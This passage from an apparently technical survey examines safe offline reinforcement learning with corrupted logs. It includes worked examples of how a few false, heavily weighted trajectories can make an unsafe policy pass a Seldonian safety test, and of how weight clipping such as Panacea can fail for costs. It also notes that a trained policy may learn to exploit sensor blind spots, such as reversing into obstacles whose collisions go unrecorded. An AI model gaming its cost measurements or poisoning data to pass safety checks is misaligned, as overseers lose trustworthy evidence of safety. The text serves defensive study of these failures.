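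With N records, their algorithm produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the reference policy and is at least as safe, to within an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is relative, so if the reference policy exceeds κ, the new one may too, although in a small test the algorithm also found safe policies when the behaviour policy was unsafe. The theorem assumes that the records are correct and independent of one another, but successive steps of one drive are not independent.

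Observation errors can take a car outside the covered states even if the log covers its normal driving. Suppose every driver in the log turns inward at least 0.10 from the boundary, and the new policy does too. If its sensor reports positions 0.05 too far inside, the car starts to turn only at 0.05. The log has no record of a car heading outward from there, so the cost critic has to extrapolate. SAFER's higher reward under attack on Car-Circle suggests that false observations shift where a car drives.

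The smoothness constant L from the earlier bounds limits this shift. If an observation error changes the action probabilities by at most Lε at each step, the distribution of states after t steps can change by at most t·Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 after 20 steps, after which coverage of normal driving guarantees nothing about the states the car visits under attack. A safety guarantee for deployment would therefore need a log that covers the policy's behaviour with false observations, but Zhang, Tran, Wei and their colleagues all define coverage for a policy that sees the true state.

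| Result | False records allowed | Coverage required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | Unknown share | All feature directions | Reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | Known share | One comparison policy | Reward |
| *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* | Known total size | One policy | Reward |
| Tran and colleagues | Share of trajectories | All feature directions, or the best policy | Reward |
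| Wei and colleagues | None | One reference policy | Reward and cost |

None of these five results combines a corrupted log with a cost limit.

### Cost labels that record real violations

A safety theorem bounds the cost as labelled in the data, so it protects people only if the labels record real violations. If the labels miss a known share of violations, a developer can compensate with a stricter limit. For example, if a contact sensor misses 20 per cent of collisions, a limit of 5 actual collisions corresponds to a limit of 4 recorded ones.

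This works only if the sensor misses the same share of collisions under the new policy, and training may change that share. Training to minimise recorded cost favours driving where the sensor misses collisions, just as it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. For instance, if the sensor misses only rear collisions, the policy may learn to reverse into obstacles.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to give helpful answers while limiting harmful ones. The cost of each answer is estimated by a separate model, trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. A safety test gives high confidence that the average estimated cost is below a limit. If the cost model wrongly rates a type of harmful answer as harmless, the test will not detect the harm.

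### Testing a policy before deployment

The test that Chittepu and colleagues use comes from Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must keep the probability of returning an unsafe policy below a chosen δ, such as 5 per cent. For a cost limit, it usually works in three steps:

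1. It splits the data and trains a candidate policy on one part.
2. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost.
3. It returns the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a later offline version for constrained decision processes. A Seldonian test can reject a bad policy but cannot make it safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method that makes an existing policy safer by rejecting some of its actions, but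 it controls expected risk and lacks the same high-probability guarantee.

The amount of data required depends on the type of confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values. If an episode can have between 0 and 300 violations, it takes about 135,000 episodes to get within 1 of the true average with 95 per cent confidence. Student's t-test uses the observed spread, and needs about 35 episodes if the standard deviation is 3.5. But the t-test assumes the sample average is roughly normally distributed, and 35 episodes could easily miss a rare one with 300 violations.

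These figures assume that the candidate policy drove the test episodes. To test it offline, the algorithm has to reuse drives by the behaviour policy and weight each one by how likely the candidate was to take the same actions, relative to the behaviour policy. The weight multiplies together one probability ratio per action. If the candidate is 5 per cent more likely to take each of 300 actions, the weight is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million, so a single drive can dominate the result.

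### How false records defeat the test

Suppose the held-out data contains 100 trajectories, each with a weight of 1, and their mean cost is 6. The candidate fails a limit of 5. Now add one false trajectory with a weight of 50 and a cost of 0. The weighted estimate becomes

(100 × 6 + 50 × 0) / (100 + 50) = 4

and the candidate appears to meet the limit.

A confidence bound can help here, because the estimate now depends heavily on one trajectory. If all 100 genuine trajectories have a cost of exactly 6, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 and a 95 per cent upper bound of about 6.2, so the candidate still fails. With two false trajectories, however, the estimate falls to 3 and the upper bound to about 4.8. The unsafe policy then passes, because the bound accounts only for chance variation among genuine records.

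*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) measured how many false trajectories such a test can tolerate. The test required the candidate's reward to be at least as high as the behaviour policy's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the candidate's reward was actually lower in both tasks, at 0.728 against 0.797 in a small grid-world and 0.145 against 0.218 in a diabetes simulation. Ozisik and Thomas started with 1,500 genuine trajectories and added copies of the most damaging false one possible, which combined the largest weight with the highest reward.

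In both tasks, one false trajectory was enough to defeat the test when it used a weighted average like the one above. When the test divided by the number of trajectories instead of the total weight, defeating it took 49 false trajectories, or 3.2 per cent of the enlarged dataset. The weighted average is not necessarily worse, though. Ozisik and Thomas explain that it estimates reward more accurately, so its result starts close to the passing mark and a small error can push it over. These numbers are a worst case, because random faults would rarely produce such a damaging trajectory.

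Their remedy, Panacea, reduces any weight above a limit c to c. For the unweighted version of the test, k false trajectories can raise the lower confidence bound on reward by up to

i · [√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k / (n + k)]

where n is the number of genuine trajectories and i is the largest possible weight. With n = 1,500, k = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 0.00068. A weight of 1,000 could therefore raise the bound by 0.68, enough to make a very bad policy look good. Panacea replaces i with c and chooses c to keep the rise within a tolerance set by the user. For a tolerance of 0.1, c is about 148 if there is one false trajectory and about 3 if there are 50.

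With Panacea's tolerance set to 0.01, the weighted test in the diabetes task withstood 64 false trajectories instead of none, and the grid-world test did not fail at any number Ozisik and Thomas tried, up to 150. But a tolerance of 1 gave the diabetes test no protection. Panacea also needs an upper bound on k, the number of false trajectories, and in these experiments they gave it the true number. Stronger clipping also makes the test more likely to reject a good policy.

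Ozisik and Thomas tested rewards. With costs, clipping a large weight can lower the estimate and let an unsafe candidate pass. Suppose the data contain 101 genuine trajectories, of which 100 have a weight of 1 and a cost of 2, and one has a weight of 50 and a cost of 20. The weighted estimate is 8, so the candidate should fail if the cost limit is 5. If the test clips the large weight to 2, the estimate falls to about 2.4 and the candidate may pass.

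### What developers can check from the log

Some false records can be detected from the log itself. A car cannot move further between two records than its top speed allows, and a recorded cost of 1 contradicts a position well inside the zone. Such contradictions prove that some records are wrong, which gives a minimum for q, but Panacea and Zhang and colleagues' theorem for partial coverage both require a maximum for the number of false records. A steady offset may produce no contradictions.

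Developers can also partly check coverage by comparing the new policy's actions with those in the log. False states can make this comparison misleading, because a wrong position may appear to fill a gap in the data. In a safety test, developers can use the weights to see whether the result depends on a few trajectories. In the example with one false trajectory, the 101 trajectories carry only as much information as about nine equally weighted ones. But developers need the behaviour policy's action probabilities to calculate the weights, and many logs do not contain them.

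The other assumptions need evidence from outside the dataset. Estimating the largest sensor error at deployment requires comparing the sensor with a more accurate instrument under the conditions the car will face. Checking the cost labels requires an independent record of violations, such as video or damage inspections.

A set of records known to be correct would help with several of these problems. Some training methods for corrupted logs already need such a set, and a developer could also run the safety test on it alone or use it to estimate q. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, q is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. However, 1 per cent of the Car-Circle log is 4,350 records, which could include every record of a particular dangerous manoeuvre.

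The auditor should therefore check records from near the boundary separately. Selecting them by recorded position would miss any that were wrongly logged as being in the middle of the zone, so finding those requires a source independent of the position sensor.
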